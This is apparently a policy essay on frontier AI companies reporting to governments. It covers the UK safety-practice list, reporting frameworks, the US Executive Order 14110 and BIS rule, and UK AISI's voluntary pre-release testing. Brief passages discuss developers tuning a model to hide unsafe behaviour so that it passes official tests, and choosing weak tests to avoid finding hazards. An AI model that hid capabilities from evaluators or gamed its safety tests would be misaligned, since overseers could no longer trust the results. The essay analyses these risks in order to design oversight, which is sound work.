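This finding is more useful than the overall scores. The highest score, 82%, is a share of the points, although the reviewers described it as a share of the practices met. A company could earn that score, about 69 of the 84 points, by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting 27 and possibly meeting the other 15. A single point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so their order means very little.

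Model reporting also counted for little in the total score. The government grouped its suggestions on reporting into three practices. If the reviewers counted each practice once, a company could fail all three and still score 93%, an A.

The reviewers treated the list as "best practice" that companies should follow. The government had not, and acknowledged in its press release that best practices for frontier AI safety did not yet exist. A low score therefore meant that a company's policy didn't match a list of promising ideas, some of them untried. The companies had also written their answers without seeing the finished list. The reviewers thought Anthropic had lost points on training data because it took the question to be about users' data. They described their work as a rapid review and published the scoring spreadsheet so that others could try different scores.

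Other readers ranked the companies differently. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards any progress towards AI smarter than humans as unacceptably dangerous. Its two reviewers, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, agreed with the Cambridge-led team that Meta's policy was the worst, but both put OpenAI clearly ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as did the commentary *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The rankings differ partly because the Cambridge-led team asked whether the policies matched the government's list, while Soares and Gray asked whether they were good.

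Soares thought the request for model reporting was "clearly good" but found none of the companies' policies close to adequate. He wanted independent experts to estimate how much risk each company posed, so that governments wouldn't have to rely on the companies' own claims. Gray found that the written answers often gave a reader little to judge, and recommended looking at companies' track records as well. Their criticism seems right for model reporting in particular, because a company can truthfully say that it supports sharing information with governments and then send them very little.

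### Bletchley

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, discussion of what governments would learn about models centred on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as backing closer collaboration between governments and developers. Mistral AI and xAI also took part, although neither was among the seven companies whose policies the government had published.

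Governments planned to develop shared methods for testing models and, where this was safe, to share the results with other countries in which the model would be available. A government could then learn about a model from another government that had tested it, rather than depending only on what the developer chose to disclose, as it would under the October list.

The UK government also launched the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced the day before the list came out. The institute was a public body set up to test frontier models, but no law required developers to submit them. Some companies gave it access, but nearly three years later, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

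## The arguments for and against telling governments more

Since 2023, researchers have given four main reasons for AI companies to tell governments more. They argue that reports would give officials early warning of powerful models, help them write better rules, prepare them for emergencies and let them check what companies claim.

### What governments would do with the information

The main argument for early warning is that it gives governments time to prepare. Belfield (2025) writes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that as recently as a year before the paper, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it. With notice before training, public testing bodies could have staff ready when training ended, cybersecurity agencies and police could prepare for misuse, and schools and job centres could plan for the model's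 effects. Belfield adds that a surprised government may overreact, which gives companies their own reason to report early.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to report dangerous AI capabilities in the US in an emergency. "Finders", such as developers, would send evidence to a coordinator in government, who would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies that can respond, before the public was told. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. With the invented model that, halfway through a 105-day training run, turned out to be far better at hacking than forecast, defenders would have more than seven weeks before training ended, and longer before release. In a similar example from the paper, the government and AI developers use a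 model's hacking skill to help defend critical infrastructure.

Officials who don't know what companies are building may also regulate the wrong thing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. But secrecy doesn't fully explain that mistake, because officials could have read about such models. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 almost a year before the European Commission published its first draft in April 2021.

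Reports could also help officials hold companies to their commitments. If a developer says before training that an outside group will have eight weeks to test the model, officials can later check whether that happened. Belfield thinks reports would also let people compare companies that give clear, accurate information with those that give vague answers.

### Who would report what to whom

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, gave the most complete account of how reporting could work. They sorted the information into three categories and proposed who should receive each.

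| Category | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, including compute, data and methods; what customers use the model for | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards and internal reviews, including cases where these failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

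When officials receive a report, they can consult specialists in fields such as national security or public health, ask the developer for more detail, run or request further tests, and recommend changes to the rules, such as a different compute threshold. Other developers check their own models for the reported risk and update their safeguards. Independent experts from universities and civil society advise both officials and developers.

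If the developer of the invented model reported the model's hacking skill under this framework, a rival would receive the test results and a description of the filters, but no details of the chips or training data. The UK's list offered other developers less, mainly highlights and lessons. The rival would have to file its own reports to receive any information, a condition that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity and expect to prevent free-riding.

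The categories overlap. A new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, which other developers should hear about, but it also makes the model more useful, which is a reason to tell only the government. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and give sample lists for cybersecurity and biology rather than an exact line. In biology, for example, the list of training data would go only to government, while results of tests on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen would go to all three groups.

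They want government recipients to have the security to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the staff and legal power to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. No single agency needs to receive everything. Biosecurity officials could receive the reports on biology and cybersecurity officials the reports on hacking.

The framework could be voluntary or compulsory. In a voluntary version, each developer may hold back because it fears exposing itself while its competitors stay silent. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. In a compulsory version, the law could penalise false reports and protect companies from liability arising from honest ones.

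### Before and during training

Belfield looked more closely at the earliest stage. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share details that they couldn't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The promise didn't specify which details. Belfield suggested eight things that a company could share before training starts:

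- when it expects training to begin and end
- how much training compute it expects to use
- what is in the training data, including any biological sequences, and how it guards against tampering
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model may approach one of the company's risk thresholds
- how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how much computing power it has and what energy it runs on
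- its physical, personnel and cyber security
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Much of this also appears in the UK's list and in the earlier proposal for training run reports. Belfield's more original point is that officials can check some of the answers against each other. If the invented model trained on 20,000 chips for 105 days, an official would expect it to have used between 5.4 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company reported 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, its chips would have been running at 5% of their peak speed, far below the usual range. There may be an innocent explanation, such as another project sharing the cluster, but the official would know what to ask. However, every figure comes from the same company, and a company that was lying carefully would make them agree. Satellite images can sometimes provide some outside evidence by confirming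 a cluster's power supply.

Belfield takes seriously the worry that reporting is a burden, but replies that companies already have all this information, because nobody starts such an expensive project without planning it. This argument is fairly convincing for dates and compute, but less so for expected capabilities, because a forecast written for a company's own engineers may need much more work before its lawyers will send it to a government.

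The paper is less helpful on what companies should publish. For five of the eight items, Belfield describes both the commercial risk and the public benefit and concludes that "these costs and benefits must be weighed against one another", without saying which is greater.

### Models that stay inside the company

Reports published after a model's release don't cover what the model did inside the company beforehand. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that developers write a system card before using a highly capable model internally, and share it with selected government bodies, along with the rules on which staff may use the model and how. Officials would then learn which dangerous capabilities the model had shown and who had access to it.

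A document written on the first day a company uses a system internally may soon be out of date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting.

Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The reports would initially cover four subjects: what worrying behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The proposal's weakness is that the company decides which changes are significant. If it decides that none are,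 it could wait 90 days to report, which is most of the time it would take to train the invented model.

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little reason to mislead because a written record could count against them later. That seems too optimistic, because the record hurts a company only if somebody discovers the truth, and discovery is least likely with internal use. Their other suggestion, giving outsiders more access, seems better. In 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' permission.

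### Leaks, trade secrets and competition law

A government that collects secrets from every frontier developer becomes an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues accept that someone could intercept the reports. They propose that developers send them securely, only to recipients who can protect them, and give the most dangerous details to fewer agencies. Belfield would have companies tell the public only that their security is adequate and give governments the specifics. These precautions seem right, but Kolt and colleagues don't follow them very strictly. Under their sample list for cybersecurity, a company would also send descriptions of its access controls and encryption standards to competitors and outside experts, and those descriptions would be useful to a thief. Splitting reports among agencies may also mean that no single official sees that two warnings concern the same danger.

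Trade secrets are easier to protect. Kolt and colleagues point out that an incident report can describe what went wrong without revealing the model's design, data or compute. The material that competitors most want would go only to government. Companies may still worry about transparency laws that make official records public. "Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation" replies that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals can already verify confidential information without publishing it, though doing the same for AI would need secure facilities and expert staff. Some secrecy may also have a motive that a trade secrets exemption wasn't meant to protect. Belfield mentions the allegation that companies hide their training data partly because it contains copyrighted work and could help people sue them.

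Confidentiality also keeps companies from reacting to each other's figures. Charnock and colleagues warn that if companies had to publish how much of their computing power they devote to internal AI research, a sudden increase at one could push the others to speed up.

Competition law mainly concerns what developers tell each other. Belfield argues that a company can tell a government or the public its costs and release dates without breaking competition law, but that telling a few rivals privately might be illegal. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing only what safety requires, or by going through a third party or a government. A warning that a certain prompt defeats safety filters should be fairly safe to share, but a developer's next release date is riskier, because rivals who know each other's plans can more easily avoid competing.

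Congress addressed a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave legal protection to companies that shared information about cyber threats (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Their paper for the research organisation RAND, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, recommends that Congress renew the law, which was due to expire in September 2025, and make clear that it covers AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI.

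### Officials who can't use the information, or misuse it

Kolt and colleagues say governments will have to learn to handle these reports. Until they do, more reports may do little good. Developers who fear punishment for silence may report everything, and "Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities" warns that this could overwhelm the people who read the reports. Unclear definitions of dangerous capabilities make the problem worse, and many of the experts interviewed for that proposal thought the existing ones were too vague. The proposed remedies are clearer definitions, a coordinator who sorts the reports, and a named agency responsible for each kind of danger. All of these need money and staff, which governments can cut. Mitch and colleagues note, for example, that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lost some of its expert security testers in early 2025.

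A government might also understand the information but misuse it. It could threaten to leak an embarrassing test result unless the company gave it better contract terms, or pass one company's plans to a rival with friends in office. Kolt and colleagues recognise that the intended recipients may misuse reports, which is partly why they ask for independence. But the American recipients they suggest include the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which are both part of the president's office. Removing company names wouldn't help, since Kolt and colleagues want government to receive the names.

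A better reply is to give the reports to a body at arm's length from ministers or the White House, and to limit by law what anyone may do with them. Those limits would protect companies only if a court or legislature was willing to enforce them against the government. This objection has the weakest answer of all, and the answer will differ between countries and administrations.

In the US, companies can also object that a duty to report forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts do allow some compulsory disclosure. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include factual, uncontroversial information about costs in certain advertisements. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and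 disinformation. A law that requires a company to report a model's training compute or the date of an incident therefore seems more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that makes it publish its opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. Requirements to report confidentially may also be easier to defend, since governments already require many confidential reports, including tax returns.

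### Would a duty to report discourage testing?

Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that doesn't test for a danger has no results to disclose. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar worry about pressure to publish. Kolt and colleagues also make nearly the opposite claim, that compulsory reporting could stop developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety. Either claim could be true, depending on what happens to a company after it reports.

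An invented example makes this clearer. A developer can run a test that has a probability of 0.2 of finding a hazard. Finding it early is worth 10 to the developer, which can fix the problem before it causes harm or a lawsuit. But the developer must report any hazard it finds, and the resulting delay costs it 15. Ignoring the price of the test itself, the expected value of testing is:

0.2 × (10 − 15) = −1

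Not testing has a value of 0, so the developer doesn't test. Now suppose the law limits how regulators may use the report. They can't fine the company for what it reveals, for instance, and must decide quickly whether the release can go ahead. If this cuts the cost of reporting to 5, the value becomes:

0.2 × (10 − 5) = +1

The developer now tests voluntarily. Its behaviour changes at the point where reporting a hazard costs it 10, the same amount it gains from finding the hazard.

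Another solution is to make testing compulsory. The developer can then no longer choose the value of 0, but it can still choose a weak test. Suppose a superficial test would find the hazard with a probability of only 0.05:

| Developer's choice | Reporting costs 15 | Reporting costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
| Superficial test | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Thorough test | −1 | +1 |

When reporting costs 15, a duty to test leads the developer to choose the superficial test, because it is less likely to find anything. When reporting costs 5, the developer prefers the thorough test even without a duty. So a duty to test needs a rule on how thorough the test must be, or testers who don't share the developer's incentives. Outside testers may still have a reason to make their tests easy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may prefer to work with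 testers whose tests are easy to pass.

Requiring an unwilling developer to test thoroughly can still be worthwhile. If other people would gain 30 from an early report of the hazard, the test has an expected value of 0.2 × (10 − 15 + 30) = +5 for everyone combined, although the developer loses 1 on average. But those people gain only if somebody acts on the report. A law that stopped regulators from ever delaying a release would reduce what developers lose by reporting, but it would also remove much of the purpose of reporting, so the limits on regulators should probably have an exception for severe dangers.

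The example assumes that a hazard stays hidden if the developer doesn't test for it. The developer has less to gain from not testing if outside researchers would probably find the hazard after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith, responsibly disclose what they find and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this protection themselves by publishing what testing they allow and promising not to suspend the accounts of people who do it.

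### The record in cybersecurity and aviation

Little of this debate rests on data about AI companies. The best direct evidence is that outside testers have found flaws that developers had missed, which supports giving outsiders access to models and safeguards more than it supports written reports. The claim about early warning hardly needs data, because a government told before training has more time than one told at release, though whether it would use that time well is a guess. The claims that reporting would improve the industry's safety culture, or that fear of having to report would make developers test less, are arguments about incentives, supported mostly by comparison with other industries.

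The most relevant precedent is cybersecurity, where the record of information sharing is discouraging. Mitch and colleagues found that the US government had set up many channels for exchanging threat information with companies, but that companies made little use of many of them or got no better information from them. Interviewees complained that what the government sent was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 17% of IT staff at organisations using threat intelligence named industry sharing centres as their main source, and between 15% and 18% named a government programme. A source can be useful without being the main one, and much of this record concerns what governments told companies, whereas frontier AI reports would mostly go from companies to governments. Still, the record suggests that setting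 up a channel is easier than making it useful. Mitch and colleagues advise governments and AI companies to begin by working out which information each side can use.

They also compared seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Companies complied less where the scheme had weak leadership, unclear requirements, poor verification or little enforcement. This is better evidence for inspections and penalties than for reporting on its own.

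Aviation offers a precedent for limiting how regulators use reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. The aviation regulator generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The scheme has received well over a million reports, so people will admit mistakes when they risk little by doing so. The effect of the reports on safety is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. A pilot who reports a mistake also risks much less than a company that reports a danger in its most valuable product.

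## Compulsory reports under a US executive order, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, three days after the UK government published its optional list, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on the most powerful models they were training or planning to train. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 rather than asking Congress for a new law. The act allows a president to demand reports from companies, inspect their records and take sworn testimony, partly to judge whether American industry can supply what national defence needs.

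The job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers. Because of the Act's purpose, BIS had to justify its questions on defence grounds. It explained in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether the best models would be available to these companies, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them.

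A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, contrasted this Cold War law with the broader worries behind the order, such as discrimination and job losses. The contrast matters less for the reports than for the rest of the order, because the reports required by section 4.2 covered weapons, hacking and theft, which are fairly clearly connected to defence.

### What developers had to report

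The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report three things on an ongoing basis:

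- **Training:** current and planned work on such models, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft.
- **Red-team results:** how the model did when testers deliberately tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the findings.

The government's standards body, NIST, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require these tests, so a developer could still avoid reporting a danger by not testing for it, as Kolt and colleagues had warned.

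Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Under such rules, the US government could have learned of a foreign training run that the developer's own government did not know about.

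### The thresholds

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that were in a single data centre, had fast connections between their machines and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

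At the peak speed that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip, such a cluster would need about 101,000 chips. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days at full speed, and between 23 and 39 days at the 30% to 50% of peak speed that is typical in practice. So the cluster duty covered machines that could train a reportable model in little more than a month.

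Neither duty would have applied to the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, because its training used slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations and its cluster of 20,000 chips was about a fifth of the reportable size. Its developer would not have had to tell the US government about the model's unexpected hacking skill.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Officials overstated the new duty. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", but the order's threshold excluded nearly all of them. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the government wanted "to know AI systems are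 safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar (Carrier Management, 2024). However, section 4.2 set no safety standard and gave officials no power to stop a release.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

The order called for continuing reports, which a single survey couldn't provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the US, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It could also have covered universities and research centres. A French developer such as Mistral AI would probably not have had to report a model it trained in France.

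The rule kept the main threshold but changed some of the other conditions:

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological models | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
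| Connections in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a reportable activity or planned one within six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions on the order's three subjects and on anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
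3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If it was unclear, the company would have seven days to explain.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, and could then stop.

A law firm's note on Mondaq (2024) warned that a company that failed to notify BIS might face criminal prosecution.

How much warning BIS received would have depended on when the company made its plans. If the company knew by 15 April that it would start a large run on 1 October, BIS would hear more than five months ahead, much more than the month's notice that Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed in Britain. But if the company decided on 16 April to start on 1 June, its first notice would be due on 15 July, six weeks into training.

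BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all rich, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The public would not have seen the companies' answers, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

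### The comments

Two business groups objected mainly to the paperwork. If 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 on each quarterly report. After consulting its members, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought this too low, since a report would need work from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing power. It wanted annual reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions, and warned that quarterly reports would also burden the officials who had to read them.

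Neither group gave its own estimate of the hours. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, each company would need about two full-time staff, which is very little for a company that can afford a 10²⁶-operation training run. Annual reports would also defeat much of the rule's purpose, because a developer could start and finish a 105-day run between reports.

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, thought that even quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a developer answered BIS's questions on 15 May and discovered a dangerous capability the next day. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and it would then have 30 days to answer new questions, so officials might not read about the discovery until mid-August. IAPS recommended extra reports outside the quarterly schedule and a voluntary way for company staff and outsiders to report directly. This seems better than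 more frequent routine reports, since most quarters would probably bring little news.

CCIA's other complaints were stronger. It objected to sending some of the industry's most sensitive secrets by email, and asked BIS to state that the reports were exempt from freedom of information requests. It also found the definition of "training" unclear. A developer might use 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, would exceed the order's threshold. But the proposed rule referred to a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, so the developer could argue that it had carried out two smaller runs.

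ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) disputed the use of compute itself as the trigger for reporting. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wanted BIS to look at what a model could do, as draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute had recommended. Capability is closer to what officials care about, but a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so test results can't trigger a report on a planned run. ITIF also wanted the rule adapted to open models. Questions about who possesses a model's weights, for instance, make little sense once anyone can download them.

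Groups worried about severe AI risks mostly supported the proposal. The Future of Life Institute called it a "promising first step". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed it and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly.

### What companies filed, and what became of the rule

In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters to the department. The department didn't name any companies, say how many reports it had received or describe any action officials had taken as a result. It also didn't mention the security of model weights,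 although companies may have reported on that too.

The reports probably came largely from the January survey, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called a "pilot survey". Secrecy made companies more willing to answer honestly, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the answers were useful. The episode shows that a government can get frontier developers to report within a few months, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the reports made anyone safer.

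The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It had lasted less than 15 months. BIS had not finished the rule by then, but did not formally drop it. The bureau's spring 2025 agenda, reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the proposal at the "final rule stage" months after the revocation. The listing probably reflects how agencies keep their lists more than any plan to issue the rule.

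### Compute as a trigger

The order's general threshold was very high for its time. Grok-3, the first announced model that Epoch AI put above it, came out a month after the order was revoked, so it's quite possible that no model on the market crossed it while the order was in force. If the duty had applied only to finished models, it might have produced no reports. The duty was useful because it also covered plans and clusters, which a government needs to hear about early.

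Compute was a reasonably good way to choose which companies to question. It limited the burden to a few rich companies and didn't depend on test results. Its main failure would have been missing dangerous models below the threshold, such as the invented example. The order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but the proposed rule left 10²⁶ unchanged. A lower threshold would have covered more models with fairly little extra work, since the first step was only an email.

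In January 2025, BIS also used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in an export rule, under which it would normally refuse licences to send the weights of closed models abroad, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The threshold is harder to defend for exports than for reporting, because a developer whose harmless model crosses it could lose a foreign market rather than just have to file some paperwork.

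### Reporting that depends on one president

The big advantage of Biden's approach was speed. BIS was collecting information within three months, while a bill in Congress could have taken years or failed. But the next president could end the duty without Congress, and he did. BIS kept its older power to survey defence suppliers, but was no longer under orders to use it on AI developers.

A finished rule might have lasted somewhat longer. The export rule formally survived the change of president, and the new administration still had its repeal on the spring 2025 agenda. But a rule has little effect if the agency in charge doesn't want to enforce it. The same is true of a law, so the Center for AI Policy's request to Congress would have solved only part of the problem, although repealing a law would at least have required a vote.

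Officials also had little chance to check companies' plans against what they later did, or to make forecasts from a series of models, because both take years of reports and the order was short-lived. Kolt and colleagues had listed BIS as a possible recipient of such reports, but it had less than a year between its survey and the order's revocation. The next order on frontier models, which Trump signed in June 2026, relied on voluntary cooperation.

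## Voluntary sharing with institutes and international bodies, 2024 to early 2026

While the American duty to report was introduced and then ended, British officials learned about frontier models mainly by testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't demand models from developers, so it works with what they agree to provide.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out the institute's job. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew. The institute would provide one, and might also pass warnings between companies that competition law or trade secrets kept from talking directly. It would not regulate, take responsibility for release decisions or declare any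 system safe.

### Negotiating access

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the UK "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government first asked for the model weights, which would have let it examine the models more deeply than by chatting with them. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for the same. Officials dropped the request once it became clear that their tests would work through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that they should never have asked.

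AISI therefore had to test models on the developers' own computers, where the developers could in principle watch. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass the tests. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

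This last condition matters most for tests on weapons. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can design advanced experiments with the first could do the same with the second. That seems reasonable for general laboratory skill, but less so for knowledge that applies only to a particular pathogen. The institute accepted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had to validate such substitutes carefully with experts.

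### What AISI sees, and when

By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI much more access than a chat interface provides. They described the arrangements on the same day in September, Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded | "Helpful-only" versions with some guardrails removed |
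| Safeguards | Prototypes, before they went live | Prototypes, with some protections switched off during tests |
| Internal documents | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Policy guidance on biological misuse |
| Live data | Scores from the filters that judge each request | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse |
| Contact | Daily at critical stages | Roughly weekly from May to August 2025 |

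Unprotected versions let testers measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and separately measure how well the safeguards stop people from using those capabilities. The AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Neither company listed training data or training compute among what it shared, so this access was no substitute for the reports on training runs that Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed.

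OpenAI's work with AISI on biological safeguards continued from one product to the next and was not tied to a single launch. For a test before a release, though, time is short. AISI described a pilot system with three tiers:

1. Automated tests across many subjects, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report.
2. If those suggest a worrying increase in ability, one to two weeks of work partly by hand, including new ways of attacking the model.
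3. If the increase is large or the second tier raises concerns, extensive testing by experts, which can take several weeks.

If each tier starts only after the previous tier's tests are finished, the third begins between ten days and three weeks after AISI receives the model. A developer that hands over a model two weeks before launch may therefore leave no time for the third tier, and the models that need it are the ones officials should worry about most. AISI called the tiers a work in progress and said they were far from drawing out everything a well-motivated attacker could get from a model.

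AISI can't test every model, and said it chose which ones to test by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as training compute and how widely people would be able to use the model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It keeps its methods secret so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. It shares findings with the developer, other parts of government and, where this is safe, other countries in which the model will be available. It publishes selected results, without commercial or security-sensitive details.

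TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. Secrecy about methods is easy to defend, but one sentence saying that a company had fixed a serious problem before release would tell users a lot, and it's hard to see what an attacker or competitor would learn from it.

### The doubts of 2024

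Six months after the Bletchley summit, it was unclear whether the companies were keeping their promises. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised access to their models before release. Citing recent press reports, it said that three of the four had failed to provide it for their latest models. In the same month, the AI Security Institute reported "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release, and promised to share more later.

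These accounts are compatible, since a company can engage for months without handing over a model. TIME later identified three frontier models that AISI had tested before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Only Gemini Ultra had been released by May 2024. So the Ada Lovelace Institute's doubts were probably fair when it raised them, and access improved afterwards.

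The Ada Lovelace Institute's other criticisms have held up better. Testers could usually only send a model requests through an interface, and couldn't inspect its training data. A developer could also change a model after the tests, which made AISI's results a poor guide to the version people were using. AISI partly addresses this by testing models after release too. The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that AISI couldn't stop or delay a release whatever it found, which is still true. It wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators powers to compel access and to block unsafe products.

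The lack of powers also affects how AISI behaves. Officials believed that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because the institute couldn't do its job without models to test. Irving told TIME that this is hard to avoid when companies take part only by choice. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be tactful about what it publishes. No published evidence shows that AISI softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

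### Joint tests with the United States

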